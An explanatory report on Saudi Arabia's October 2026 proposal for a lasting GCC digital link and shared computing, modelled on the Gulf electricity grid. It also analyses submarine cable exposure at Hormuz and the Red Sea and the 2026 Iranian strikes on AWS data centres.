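# Saudi Arabia's October 2026 proposal to link Gulf networks and computing power

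## What Saudi Arabia asked its Gulf neighbours to do

The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) is a group of six Arab monarchies: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. On 18 October 2026, at a meeting of GCC telecommunications ministers in Bahrain, Saudi Arabia urged the other five to link their digital networks permanently and integrate their computing power, with each state keeping authority over its own data. Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi minister of communications and information technology, made the request in a speech, and the Saudi daily Al-Madina published an official Arabic summary that evening. Alswaha said that Saudi Arabia had already submitted a proposal for the network link. The link is modelled on the high-voltage grid through which the six states exchange electricity.

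The whole programme would require cables, sites and electricity for data centres, a supply of AI chips, a way to run one country's computing work in another, rules on whose law governs the data, and the consent of six governments. The official summary covers cables, electricity and markets in some detail. It contains nothing on chips, and its only point on data law is the general condition that integration should preserve sovereignty.

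### The GCC and its telecommunications ministers

The six states founded the GCC in 1981. It has no parliament that could pass laws binding on them, so each state carries out GCC agreements through its own ministries and laws. The heads of state meet in a Supreme Council, and the foreign ministers in a Ministerial Council below it. Committees of other ministers handle subjects such as energy or telecommunications.

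Saudi Arabia sent its proposal to the General Secretariat, the GCC's permanent staff in Riyadh, and to Bahrain, which held the GCC's rotating one-year presidency in 2026. On the day of Alswaha's speech, the Secretariat's head, Secretary-General Jasem Albudaiwi, told a meeting of the foreign ministers in Manama that the Secretariat works with the member states to carry out their leaders' directives, according to Shabiba's *في اجتماع المنامة.. وزراء خارجية الخليج يناقشون تسريع مشاريع الربط المائي والكهربائي* (2026). The state that holds the presidency chairs meetings throughout the organisation. In July, for example, a Bahraini undersecretary chaired a meeting of the GCC's postal officials, according to Al-Bilad's *مملكة البحرين تترأس الاجتماع السابع والثلاثين للجنة رؤساء ووكلاء البريد* (2026). The Secretariat can study a proposal and the presidency can help to get it onto an agenda, but neither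 can commit the other governments to build or pay for anything.

Alswaha was addressing the Ministerial Committee for Post and Telecommunications, which held its 29th meeting in October 2025 and its 30th a year later. The committee's work starts with the undersecretaries, the senior officials just below each minister. In 2025 the undersecretaries, under a Kuwaiti chair, reviewed the telecoms work plan to prepare for the ministers' October session, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Saudi Arabia Participates in 31st GCC Post and Telecommunications Undersecretaries Meeting* (2025). The ministers then discussed the undersecretaries' conclusions and checked progress on the decisions of their own previous session, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Bahrain Reaffirms Commitment to Regional Digital Cooperation*.

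The committee's decisions range from guidance to unified laws. According to the GCC (2023), ministers at an earlier session adopted a guiding framework for protecting personal information and an action plan for telecoms. They also approved a unified law on express mail companies, and Saudi Arabia launched a research award. A guiding framework lets each state decide how far to go, while a unified law presents all six with the same text. A digital link is a bigger undertaking than any of these because somebody has to build it, then run it and pay for it every year.

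### Computing power, network capacity and data sovereignty

Computing power is the capacity of processors to train and run AI models and other software. Training means building an AI model from data, and inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Most of this work takes place in data centres, buildings that house large numbers of processors with their power supply and cooling. AI chips, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia designs, are processors suited to the calculations AI models need.

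The industry usually states the size of a data centre as the electrical power it can supply to its equipment, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). If an AI chip and the electronics around it draw two kilowatts, one megawatt can run 500 of them. The measure is convenient because electricity limits how much equipment an operator can install, but a 100 MW building may hold the newest AI chips, ordinary servers for banking and websites, or empty racks. *Saudi Arabia urges GCC to integrate digital networks, computing power* (Arab News, 2026) puts the country's data centre capacity at 68 MW in 2021 and projects more than 467 MW by 2026, but we can't tell from either figure how many AI chips the country has.

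The corresponding measure for networks is terabits per second (Tbps), or trillions of bits per second. A high-definition video stream takes roughly five million bits per second, so a 1 Tbps connection could carry about 200,000 streams at once. If it carried nothing else, the same connection would take about two and a quarter hours to move a petabyte of data, a plausible size for a large archive or a set of training data. A government that wants to use processors in a neighbouring country therefore has to consider the network connection as well as the data centre.

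Data sovereignty is a state's legal authority over its data, including the authority to decide who may read the data or demand a copy. It is separate from the data's physical location, but location can affect that authority. If a Kuwaiti hospital stored its records in a data centre in Saudi Arabia, Kuwaiti law would still apply to the hospital, but the machines would be within reach of Saudi courts and police unless the two governments had agreed otherwise. Alswaha's request raises this difficulty because he asked, in the same sentence, for closer integration of computing and for sovereignty to remain intact.

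### The speech of 18 October

The summary in Al-Madina is the fullest account of what Alswaha said. *المملكة تدعو إلى ربط رقمي مستدام بين دول مجلس التعاون* (2026), in Alyaum, has the same opening and carries the byline of the Saudi Press Agency, the state news agency, so the wording is almost certainly the government's. Alswaha may have said more than the summary includes.

Alswaha set out three goals for Gulf integration: moving from digital resilience to AI leadership, integrating energy and computing while preserving data sovereignty, and building shared markets to support entrepreneurship and global competitiveness.

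Digital resilience means that networks and services keep working when part of them is damaged. Alswaha said that Saudi Arabia had helped to keep data and communications flowing in the GCC states by adding more than 8.4 Tbps of international capacity, for a total of 18 Tbps. He then said that the kingdom had submitted its proposal for a digital link "along the lines of the electricity link" to the Secretariat and the presidency. He called the link *mustadam*, which is usually translated as "sustainable". Here "lasting" is probably closer, since he had just described capacity that Saudi Arabia supplied on its own and was now proposing a standing arrangement that all six states would share. It is less clear how such a link would lead to leadership in AI, which also requires chips, because everything specific under this pillar concerns keeping communications running.

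On energy and computing, Alswaha said that Saudi Arabia had made available a range of sites and 14 GW of electrical capacity for data centres to serve the kingdom, the GCC, the wider region and the world. He called for a lasting model of cooperation "in these centres", meaning the data centres on the sites that Saudi Arabia is offering. The summary contains no request that Qatar or the UAE open their own data centres to the rest of the GCC. Read plainly, the proposal would have the neighbours take part in a Saudi build-out, but Alswaha did not say whether they would do so as customers, as investors or as governments with reserved space.

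The passage on markets is the most conventional. Alswaha urged the six to open their markets to one another's companies and to align their technical standards, so that Gulf firms could stop competing mainly within the region and start competing globally. He said that the GCC states are home to more than 20 billion-dollar companies and that the Gulf takes about 95% of the region's venture capital. For computing, aligned standards could mean that a cloud company with security approval in Oman would not have to go through the whole process again in Kuwait. (A cloud company rents out computing power and storage over a network.)

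Alswaha closed by saying that the next stage requires the six GCC states to work as a single system in data, computing, cloud services and AI, with connected infrastructure that citizens and companies can easily use across all of them.

These requests are at very different stages. A document exists for the digital link, and Alswaha named the offices that have it. For cooperation in data centres, Saudi Arabia has offered land and power and appealed to its neighbours to work out terms. For the single system in data, computing, cloud and AI, it has made only an appeal. News reports that describe all three as "the Saudi proposal" make the computing half look further along than it is.

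English wording has made the request even less clear. Arab News summarised it as a call to "create a shared digital network and pool computing resources", under a headline that used the milder verb "integrate". The Arabic refers to a link *between* the states and *takamul* in computing capabilities, a noun for parts that complete one another. A pool is usually a common stock that every member may draw on under agreed rules. *Takamul* could describe that, but it could equally describe an arrangement in which each state kept its own data centres and let foreign customers rent them, or one in which each agreed to act as backup for another. A government could accept either of those looser arrangements and still refuse a pool.

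### What the proposal leaves open

The public summary does not give a cost, operator, timetable or legal form for the digital link. The comparison with electricity hints at a dedicated operator, since the GCC Interconnection Authority runs the shared grid. Alswaha did not say whether that authority would also run the data link, whether the six Gulf states would set up a new body, or whether existing telecom companies would run it under contract.

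The legal form would determine how firmly the members are bound. The six governments could sign a treaty, own a company jointly, or have their telecom regulators exchange memoranda that any of them could later ignore. Members could split the cost equally or by use, and the choice would affect Saudi Arabia and Bahrain very differently because they differ so much in size. There is also no stated capacity or route. Saudi Arabia has a land border with four of the other members and a causeway to Bahrain, so the simplest layout would run everything through Saudi territory. That might be cheap to build, but it would leave the other five dependent on one neighbour and exposed to any problem with its cables.

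The document held by the Secretariat and Bahrain may settle some of these points. Until one of the governments publishes it, outsiders cannot judge whether Saudi Arabia has proposed an engineering project or a principle.

### What was new since 2025

Alswaha had spoken to the same committee a year earlier, on 8 October 2025 going by the date in Saudi Gazette's *Alswaha* (2025). The newspaper's caption places that meeting in Riyadh, but the Saudi ministry's *Communications Minister Meets with His Bahraini Counterpart* (MCIT, 2025) places it in Kuwait.

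The 2025 speech was much more general. Alswaha told the ministers that they had a "golden opportunity" for digital integration and partnerships in AI, according to MCIT's *Communications Minister Stresses Importance of Gulf Integration in Technology, AI* (2025). He put the Gulf economy at about $2.3 trillion, which is 2% of the world's output and half of the Arab world's. He also praised the Digital Cooperation Organization, an international body that Saudi Arabia launched in Riyadh. The ministry's summary includes no digital link, comparison with the electricity grid or shared computing. The summary is short, so he may have mentioned them, but the ministry is very unlikely to have left out a proposal it wanted to announce.

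Cooperation in digital infrastructure was already among the main topics of the 2025 meeting, as MEA Tech Watch reported from the Bahraini side. By October 2026 Saudi Arabia had added a written proposal, a working precedent to copy, and an offer of its own cables, land and electricity.

The emphasis had also moved towards keeping networks running. The Saudi summary does not explain why, but recent events suggest an explanation. Later in October, the official chairing the GCC's ministerial committee for digital government said that Iranian attacks on data centres and internet lines had shown digital infrastructure to be part of the security system, according to the headline of Akhbar Al-Khaleej's *خلال ترؤسه الاجتماع العاشر للجنة الوزارية للحكومة الرقمية بدول مجلس التعاون* (2026). Such attacks give ministers a more immediate reason to want spare routes than to want a share of the AI market.

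### What the ministers decided

At the 30th meeting, the ministers could have adopted the proposal, referred it to officials for study, or simply listened to Alswaha describe it.

The most detailed record of decisions is a report from Qatar's state news agency, published in Al-Arab as *قطر تشارك في الاجتماع الثلاثين للجنة الوزارية للبريد والاتصالات بدول مجلس التعاون* (2026). The ministers discussed and approved the items that the undersecretaries had referred to them from a meeting on 27 September 2026. The topics were telecoms legislation and regulation, internet-based applications and services, roaming, space, post, progress on the telecoms work plan, performance indicators for the sector, and international cooperation. Neither the digital link nor shared computing is listed.

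That is suggestive but not conclusive, because "progress on the work plan" could cover a good deal and a news agency does not print every agenda paper. Still, the approved items all came through the undersecretaries, whereas Alswaha described a proposal that Saudi Arabia had sent to the Secretariat and the presidency. He did not say when. If Saudi Arabia sent it after 27 September, the undersecretaries could not have prepared it for a decision.

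Qatar's minister, Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, spoke in favour of developing initiatives that bring the GCC states closer together, which is compatible with supporting the Saudi idea but does not commit Qatar to anything. Al-Arab reported that he and Alswaha also met separately on the margins. The headline in Bahrain's Gulf Daily News, *Call to enhance GCC postal and telecom co-operation* (2026), was no more specific, although Bahrain was both the host and one of the proposal's two recipients. No known statement from Kuwait, Oman, the UAE or the Secretariat records a decision on the proposal.

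The available evidence therefore supports only the weakest of the three outcomes, that Saudi Arabia submitted a proposal and its minister told the others about it. It is not known whether they also referred it for study. The undersecretaries prepare the ministers' agenda, so the papers for their next meeting are a likely place for the proposal to appear.

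## The shared electricity grid that serves as the model

The electricity link joins the national grids of the six GCC states through a high-voltage line along the western side of the Gulf. The GCC Interconnection Authority (GCCIA), a company that the six governments own through ministries and state bodies, built the main line and runs it from Dammam in eastern Saudi Arabia.

### Why the six states built it

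A power system needs spare generating capacity because a plant can fail without warning. Neighbouring power systems seldom lose plants at the same time, so they need less spare capacity in total if they can share electricity. This reduction was the main argument for the link.

According to GCCIA's *Our Story*, the undersecretaries of the electricity and water ministries agreed on the idea of a shared grid in Bahrain in September 1982. Two feasibility studies, from 1984 to 1986 and from 1988 to 1990, were favourable. The GCC's heads of state did not approve a first phase until December 1997, and a Saudi royal decree established GCCIA in 2001. Financing stayed uncertain until oil revenues rose in the early 2000s. Work began in 2004, and the grids of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Qatar were exchanging power by 2009. The UAE joined in April 2011. Oman, whose grid connects to the main line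 through the UAE's, became a full member in 2014.

The project took 27 years from the first meeting to the first delivery of power. Construction took roughly the last five. Studies, approvals and fundraising took up the rest, and a digital link would have to go through the same stages.

### Who owns it and how they divided the cost

GCCIA has about $1.53 billion of paid-up capital. The amounts below come from GCCIA's *Our Shareholders*, and the percentages follow from them.

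| State | Joined | Shareholder | Capital (US$ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 2009 | Saudi Electricity Company | 484.8 | 31.6% |
| Kuwait | 2009 | Kuwait Investment Authority | 409.7 | 26.7% |
| UAE | 2011 | Abu Dhabi Water and Electricity Authority | 236.3 | 15.4% |
| Qatar | 2009 | Ministry of Finance | 179.5 | 11.7% |
| Bahrain | 2009 | Ministry of Finance and National Economy | 138.0 | 9.0% |
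| Oman | 2014 | Ministry of Finance | 85.9 | 5.6% |

Each state's share in the grid is based on how much generating capacity the link would save it, as estimated in the study that ended in 1990. States expected to save more capacity paid for more of the line. This is why Kuwait holds a far larger share than the UAE, which has a much larger economy. The basis for the shares is set out in the General Agreement among the six governments, which Oman published with its Royal Decree 25/2015.

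The members paid for the first phase by buying shares in these proportions. They also pay annual fees towards the authority's running costs in the same proportions, and whatever the authority earns in one year reduces the next year's fees. Because the 1990 estimate would become outdated, the agreement requires the members to restudy the savings every five years using the original method and adjust the percentages if necessary.

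### How much power a state may draw

Saudi Arabia's grid runs at 60 hertz, meaning its alternating current completes 60 cycles a second, while the other five grids run at 50 hertz. Engineers cannot directly join grids with different frequencies, because all the generators on an alternating-current network have to turn in step. The shared line therefore runs at 50 hertz, even where it crosses Saudi territory, and the Saudi grid connects to it through a converter station. The station turns alternating current into direct current, which has no frequency, and then back into alternating current at the other frequency. Saudi Arabia can send or receive at most 1,200 MW through the station.

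Within these physical limits, how much a state may use the line depends on the rights it holds. The General Agreement leaves the allocation of those rights to a more detailed Power Exchange and Trading Agreement, under which the authority gives each state basic rights and states can buy more at auction. Every member can also use the link in an emergency, and the governments agreed that emergency support takes priority over the authority's profits.

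In return, each state must maintain enough generating capacity and operating reserve of its own. Otherwise a member could stop building power plants and rely on its neighbours' spare capacity. The authority can charge a state that falls short and suspend its rights. As a last resort it can disconnect the state's grid, but only with the approval of the GCC's electricity ministers. In the annexes, however, the governments set the initial charges for missing reserves and capacity at zero, which seems to weaken the penalties.

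### Sharing reserves: a worked example

Suppose each of six power systems can suddenly lose 100 MW. With separate grids, each needs 100 MW of spare capacity, or 600 MW in total. If they link their grids and no more than two ever fail at the same time, 200 MW is enough for all six, so they need 400 MW less generating capacity.

The saving depends entirely on the assumption about simultaneous failures. If a single event disables four systems, they need 400 MW, which is 200 MW more than the shared reserve. If the reserve is spread evenly over the six states and the event also knocks out the reserve plants in those four, only about 67 MW is left to share.

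If each system in the example is in trouble 1% of the time and the failures are unrelated, three or more will be in trouble together about 0.002% of the time, or ten minutes a year. One event per decade that disables four systems for a whole day would add an average of 2.4 hours a year, about 14 times as much. Planners who looked only at unrelated failures would therefore miss nearly all of this risk.

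Sharing reserve power helps less when several states run short at the same time. This could happen in the Gulf, where all six states run their air conditioning hardest in the same months and a regional war could damage power plants in several of them at once. The same limit applies to sharing spare data centres and cable routes.

### How much the states have used it

The link is used for emergency support and trade. Its designers intended it mainly for emergencies, according to Alaqeel, a former researcher at the Saudi energy research centre KAPSARC.

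The authority has stepped in more than 2,700 times since 2009 to prevent outages, many of them in summer, according to The Daily Tribune's *Record demand amid heatwave*. The newspaper's headline calls these 2,700 avoided blackouts, which is hard to believe because the six states would otherwise have had a blackout about every second day. Most of the cases were probably plant failures that national reserves could have covered at a higher cost.

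Oman provides better evidence. Its state power buyer reported that the link had prevented power failures in the northern half of the country on several occasions, according to Oman Observer's *Gulf electricity grid to generate $30 bn in power savings*. In 2016 the Omani regulator allowed the buyer to count the link towards the reserves it must plan for. That decision could lead to blackouts if the link fails, so the regulator presumably found the record convincing.

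The grid's members traded only about 5,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) between 2009 and 2023 (Arab Times, *GCC grid saves $3bn since 2009*, 2024). In 2024 alone they exchanged 1,795.9 GWh, an average flow of roughly 200 MW (Emirates 24/7, *GCC Maintains 21.8% of Global Oil Output Despite 5.4% Production Dip*). The six states generated about 876,000 GWh in 2025, up 9.6% on the year before (Ameerudheen, *Oman backs stronger Gulf power and water links*, 2026). In 2024, after 15 years of operation, exchanges therefore came to about 0.2% of the electricity the six states generated.

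The trade has become important to Kuwait, though. Its audit bureau approved contracts for up to 169 million dinars (about $550 million) of electricity through the authority for April to December 2025, according to Power Line's *Kuwait secures approval for GCCIA imports to stabilise summer power supply* (2025). Kuwait may not have spent the full amount, but it is not far below the authority's $690 million valuation of all the energy exchanged from 2009 to 2023.

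### What the savings figures measure

The authority put the members' savings from 2009 to 2023 at about $3 billion. Later official figures are $540.5 million for 2024, more than $952 million for 2025, and above $5.2 billion in total. Savings for the three periods add up to only about $4.5 billion, so the official total may include part of 2026 or a revision of earlier years.

These are estimates of what the states would have spent without the link. GCCIA's *Interconnection Benefits* lists the components:

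- power plants that the members did not have to build;
- fuel, operation and maintenance;
- spinning reserve, meaning plants that run below full output so that they can respond within seconds;
- outages avoided;
- gains from trade;
- lower carbon dioxide emissions;
- telecom fibre that the members did not have to lay.

The savings from not building a power plant are easier to estimate than the value of avoiding an outage. A planner can price the plant, provided the state would otherwise have built it. To value the avoided outage, the planner has to multiply the number of customers who would have lost power by how long they would have lost it and by an assumed cost to them, and nobody can observe any of the three.

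Trade seems to contribute little to the grid's savings. In 2024, the grid saved $540.5 million on 1,795.9 GWh, or about $300 per megawatt-hour, several times the cost of generating electricity from gas. Cheaper power cannot explain a saving that large, so most of it must come from building fewer plants, holding smaller reserves and having fewer outages.

Arab Times gave a partial breakdown for 2009 to 2023: $950 million from reduced generating capacity, 180 million Kuwaiti dinars (roughly $590 million) from lower operating costs, and the $690 million of exchanged energy. That leaves nearly $800 million of the $3 billion unexplained. The same article put total economic savings at $20 billion, which matches none of the other figures. The link has very probably repaid its original $1.5 billion, since the first two items alone total about that much, but the larger totals are less certain.

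### Recent expansion

The authority plans to invest more than $3.5 billion over a decade, according to Power Line's *GCCIA plans USD3.5 billion investment to transform Gulf into power export hub* (2025). The governments paid for the first phase in advance as shareholders, but the authority's chief executive, Ahmed Al-Ebrahim, told Zawya that future funding would come from financial institutions rather than from the member states. The authority borrows for new projects and recovers the cost through the members' annual fees, so the states still pay, but over many years.

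The largest current project is a direct line to Oman, which the authority launched in February 2026. It will run 530 kilometres from Al-Sila in the UAE to Ibri in Oman, according to Zawya. Saudi Gulf Projects' *GCCIA Launches $700 million Worth Direct Power Interconnection Project with Oman* (2026) put the cost at about $700 million, with the Qatar Fund for Development and Sohar International Bank providing $600 million. Development funds in Kuwait and Abu Dhabi have lent another $224 million and $205 million, respectively, to strengthen the connections to Kuwait and the UAE.

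The authority had expected to open a line to Iraq, the first outside the GCC, in April 2026. The opening slipped to September, and in August security concerns delayed it again, according to MEED's *Iraq-GCC grid link delayed amid security concerns* (2026).

Nine days before Alswaha's speech, MEED's *UAE and Saudi Arabia plan electricity interconnection* (2026) reported that the two members would assess power trading and a grid connection under a wider bilateral agreement. The General Agreement allows such lines if they do not harm the shared grid. Two states that want a data connection could likewise build one without waiting for the other four.

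### The authority already leases optical fibre

The power lines also carry optical fibre, which the authority needs to control the grid. It installed more than it needed and has leased out the surplus since at least January 2010. That month it signed a 15-year lease with STC-Bahrain, a mobile operator, for a pair of fibres from Ghunan in Saudi Arabia to Jesra in Bahrain (Saudi Press Agency, 2010). This was dark fibre, meaning the tenant supplies the equipment that sends light through it. By then the cable ran about 800 kilometres from Kuwait to Qatar, with a 41-kilometre undersea branch to Bahrain, and the authority was about to extend it to the UAE.

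By 2015 most Gulf telecom operators had connected to the network, Al-Ebrahim told Energy Magazine (2015). He said the authority wanted to use such revenue to reduce members' fees. In December 2017 the Saudi telecom regulator, CITC, licensed the authority to lease capacity to telecom companies in the kingdom (*Communications and Information Technology Commission Issues Telecom Facilities Leasing License*, 2017).

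In February 2026 Batelco (2026), a Bahraini telecom company, announced that it had renewed its agreement with the authority, whose fibre it uses for a network of more than 1,400 kilometres that links the GCC countries and connects to submarine cables. Another company, Alliance Networks, planned to reach all six states in the same way, according to Capacity Media's *Alliance Networks to boost connectivity in the Gulf region*.

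A modest digital link was already running along the grid's towers when Saudi Arabia made its proposal. It operates under a commercial lease, which does not commit the six governments to maintain a given capacity or help each other in an emergency. The Saudi proposal could add that commitment, more fibre, or both. However, more fibre on the same towers would add little resilience, because one damaged tower can cut both power and data.

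### How far the comparison with electricity holds

Electricity is almost completely interchangeable. Once Saudi power has passed through the converter, it runs a Kuwaiti air conditioner as well as Kuwaiti power does. It also carries no confidential information, so the supplier can see how much the neighbour takes but not what any household or ministry does with it.

A computing job depends on particular chips, software and data. Suppose a Bahraini hospital uses an AI model to read X-rays and its data centre fails. Spare processors in Kuwait will help only if the model runs on that type of chip, engineers have already installed the right software, and the patients' records are there or can still be sent. Moving the records abroad would also raise the question of data sovereignty. The converter station solved the frequency problem once for every customer on the grid, but engineers have to prepare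 each computing service for its backup site separately.

Idle reserves also cost more in computing. A gas turbine can stand by for decades, but an AI chip loses much of its value within a few years as faster ones appear, so few governments would buy thousands and leave them switched off. A more realistic reserve would be chips doing less urgent work, which their owner agrees to interrupt when a neighbour needs them. Computing is easier to share than electricity in one respect, because some of the work can wait. An engineer can pause training a model and resume hours later from a saved copy, while a grid has to match supply and demand every second.

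Much of the financial and legal arrangement would carry over. The states could again divide costs by expected benefit, although the benefit would be harder to estimate than the number of power plants avoided. They could also guarantee each member a share of capacity and auction the rest. Network capacity would be measured in terabits per second, and computing would have to be measured in hours on a specified type of chip, since megawatts are a poor measure of computing work.

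A joint operator would suit the digital link particularly well. Under the General Agreement, no member may nationalise or confiscate the authority's assets. If a jointly owned cable had the same protection, the other five members would depend less on Saudi goodwill where the cable crossed Saudi territory. That protection would be too narrow for computing, because a government can copy data without confiscating anything.

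The General Agreement also assumes that one power buyer and one grid operator take part from each state. Most Gulf states have several competing telecom companies, and the possible customers for computing include ministries, banks, universities and start-ups. A joint operator would have to either deal with all of them or sell in bulk to national resellers.

The comparison is therefore much stronger for the network than for the computing, and Alswaha drew it only for the network. Cable capacity is interchangeable, like electricity, and customers can encrypt what they send so the operator cannot read it.

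## Linking the networks so that traffic survives damage

Most of the data entering or leaving a Gulf state travels through optical fibre, in submarine cables or overland lines. When one cable breaks, operators can reroute its traffic if they have enough capacity on a second cable and the same event has not broken that one too. The second condition is hard to meet in the Gulf because many cables pass through the same two narrow stretches of sea.

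### How Gulf data reaches the rest of the world

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is the only sea route out of the Gulf. A submarine cable from Kuwait, Bahrain or Qatar to Asia or Europe has to pass through the strait unless it comes ashore first. The main systems there include AAE-1, FALCON, Gulf Bridge International (GBI) and Tata TGN-Gulf, according to IntelliNews' *The Strait of Hormuz is also a digital chokepoint*.

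These cables lie close together. *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026) explains that cable companies need a permit to work in a country's waters, and that they laid all the cables on the Omani side of the strait because of long-standing problems with Iran. Mauldin is a research director at TeleGeography, a telecom research firm. However, Windward's *Alcatel Pauses Gulf Subsea Cable Repairs as Iran Demands ‘Protection Fees’*, which cites the same firm, places FALCON and GBI in Iranian waters. Both accounts could be right if the main lines stay on the Omani side and only branches enter Iranian waters, since two of the cables in the area land in Iran.

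Even the number of cables is uncertain. In May 2026 the International Cable Protection Committee, the cable industry's body, counted five active systems in the strait (*Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). TeleGeography later counted six, and an Iranian commander spoke of seven. Part of the difference comes from cables with several branches. The law firm Steptoe, for example, includes SEA-ME-WE 5, but Noon Post describes a branch of it that runs from Qalhat in Oman to Fujairah in the UAE, both outside the strait.

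Of the six states, Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar are the most exposed, although all three also have overland lines to Saudi Arabia, and Kuwait has one to Iraq. The UAE brings most of its submarine cables ashore at Fujairah, on the ocean side of the strait, where Oman also has a long coast. Saudi Arabia receives the vast majority of its international bandwidth through its Red Sea coast. Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) states that Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend entirely on cables under the strait. But Mauldin, who studies these networks professionally, wrote that none of the Gulf states he covered relies wholly on submarine cables, though the overland lines may be too small to carry all the traffic if the sea cables fail.

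The Red Sea is the other weak point. Its southern end passes Yemen, where the Houthi movement has attacked shipping since 2023. In 2024 a ship damaged by the Houthis dragged its anchor for two weeks and broke three cables, which took six months to repair. Four more cables failed in September 2025. Kuwait reported disruption from a cut in the FALCON cable, and internet users in the UAE complained of slow connections, according to Fortune (2025). Three of the four took five months to repair, and the last was still out of service in March 2026.

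Cable damage endangers the Gulf states themselves, but news reports often exaggerate what the world would lose. *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet* (Cochrane, 2026) says the route through Egypt and the Red Sea carries about 30% of global traffic. *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives Mauldin's figures of about 3% of global international demand for the Red Sea and less than 1% of international bandwidth for Hormuz.

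An overland line across Saudi Arabia to the Red Sea avoids Hormuz. From there, traffic for Europe can go north through Egypt without passing Yemen. Traffic for India has to turn south past Yemen or take a very long detour. Every extra 1,000 kilometres of fibre adds about five milliseconds of delay. The Saudi route therefore protects connections to Europe much better than connections to Asia. For Asia, the better exits are on the coasts of Oman and the eastern UAE.

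### What the Iranian attacks of 2026 damaged

The war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran from the end of February 2026 severely damaged data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. The best-documented cases all involve Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into "availability zones" with separate buildings and power. If one zone fails, a customer with copies in the others can keep operating.

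On 1 March drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE and knocked out two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. One strike started a fire in zone mec1-az2. Emergency crews cut the power, and at least 60 cloud services had problems, according to Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted*. A strike near an AWS site in Bahrain also took that site offline. Iran confirmed that it had aimed at Amazon's cloud.

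Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, recorded more failed connections to both regions from 1–2 March and for several days afterwards, which supports AWS's account. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) also repeats AWS's report of structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from fighting the fires. AWS urged customers to back up their data or move to regions elsewhere.

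Drone activity disrupted the AWS region in Bahrain again on 23 March, although AWS did not list this as a new event on its status page, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). At the start of April, the Financial Times reported that another Iranian attack had damaged AWS there. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's site after an Iranian strike but did not name the company, according to DigiBanglaTech's *AWS Infrastructure Hit* (2026).

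AWS has not recovered from these attacks. On 30 April it said that the UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications, and Cloudflare's data showed that traffic to the region stayed low through the second quarter (Ohlsen, *Natural disasters and government interference*). On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in mec1-az2. The Bahrain region, with damage in several zones, was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Customers had to move their work to other regions (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). AWS gave no recovery date, and the UAE was considering underground data centres (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*).

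A digital link could not have prevented any of this. Ohlsen attributes the fall in traffic to physical damage in the data centres, not a network fault. Good connections would have helped customers copy their data out in time, but data stored in only one building was lost along with that building.

There is much less evidence of damage to internet lines. In October the official chairing the GCC's digital government committee said Iran had attacked internet lines as well as data centres. But no cable in the Strait of Hormuz had been damaged by late May, according to Cochrane, and Cloudflare's reviews of major disruptions in the first half of 2026 list no cable cuts in the Gulf. The official may have meant smaller lines on land, or lines serving the data centres. No public record of outages or repairs settles the question.

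The war did obstruct repairs and construction. On 9 May an Iranian military spokesman said that Iran would charge fees on internet cables, The National (2026) reported. Windward, an Israeli shipping intelligence company, said that Alcatel Submarine Networks, one of the largest cable installers, had paused repairs across the region because of the threat. Alcatel did not answer the newspaper's questions, so the extent of the pause is unconfirmed. Cable construction in the Gulf also stopped, according to Total Telecom's *The Persian Gulf topped our 2026 cable risk index*.

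The threats have since become more specific. Two Iranian security officials told Reuters in October that Iran had detailed plans to hit Gulf cables if the United States and Israel attacked again, and one said Iran would try to prevent repairs. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a research centre in Washington, read the threats as an attempt to make Gulf governments and American companies press for restraint, which would work even if Iran cut no cables.

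In the same month, at least four ships linked to Iran lingered over cables in the Gulf of Oman, according to Windward tracking data that Ynet relayed from the Financial Times. One tanker circled 2Africa, an unfinished cable, for four hours. Tankers under sanctions often switch off their tracking systems to hide cargoes, so doing that proves little. Slowing down and turning only above cable corridors is harder to explain. Fujairah is attractive for landing cables because it is on the Gulf of Oman, outside the Strait of Hormuz. These ships were in the same waters, so landing cables at Fujairah reduces the risk from the strait but doesn't remove the risk from Iran.

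### The capacity Saudi Arabia says it added

According to the official summary of Alswaha's speech in Al-Madina, Saudi Arabia added at least 8.4 Tbps, raising capacity by about 80%, to 18 Tbps. These figures do not quite match. Going from 9.6 to 18 Tbps is an increase of 87.5%, while an increase of exactly 80% would mean adding only 8 Tbps to 10. The mismatch may be harmless. The total could be 18.9 Tbps (10.5 plus 8.4, an 80% increase), rounded down to 18 for the speech, or operators could have added 8.4 Tbps while retiring 0.4 Tbps of older capacity.

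A bigger problem is that nobody outside the Saudi government can tell what the 18 Tbps measures. It could be the kingdom's connections to the whole world, its connections to the other five states, or the share of either that it reserves for those states. A total can also count the same traffic twice, because data going from Kuwait to Europe uses capacity from the Kuwaiti border to the Red Sea and then from there onwards. If the 18 Tbps were the sum of two equal legs, it would carry only 9 Tbps from end to end. The summary omits the dates of the increase, which companies supplied the capacity, and how much of it anyone used.

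An increase of this size is plausible, because operators can raise the capacity of a fibre already in the ground by installing better equipment at its ends, which is much quicker than laying a new cable. Mauldin had also pointed to a shortage of overland capacity in March. But no known independent measurement confirms the figure, and there is little sign that the neighbours would have gone offline without the increase. The Hormuz cables were intact at least until late May, so the extra capacity probably served as insurance or made up for cables out of service in the Red Sea.

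### What a permanent link requires

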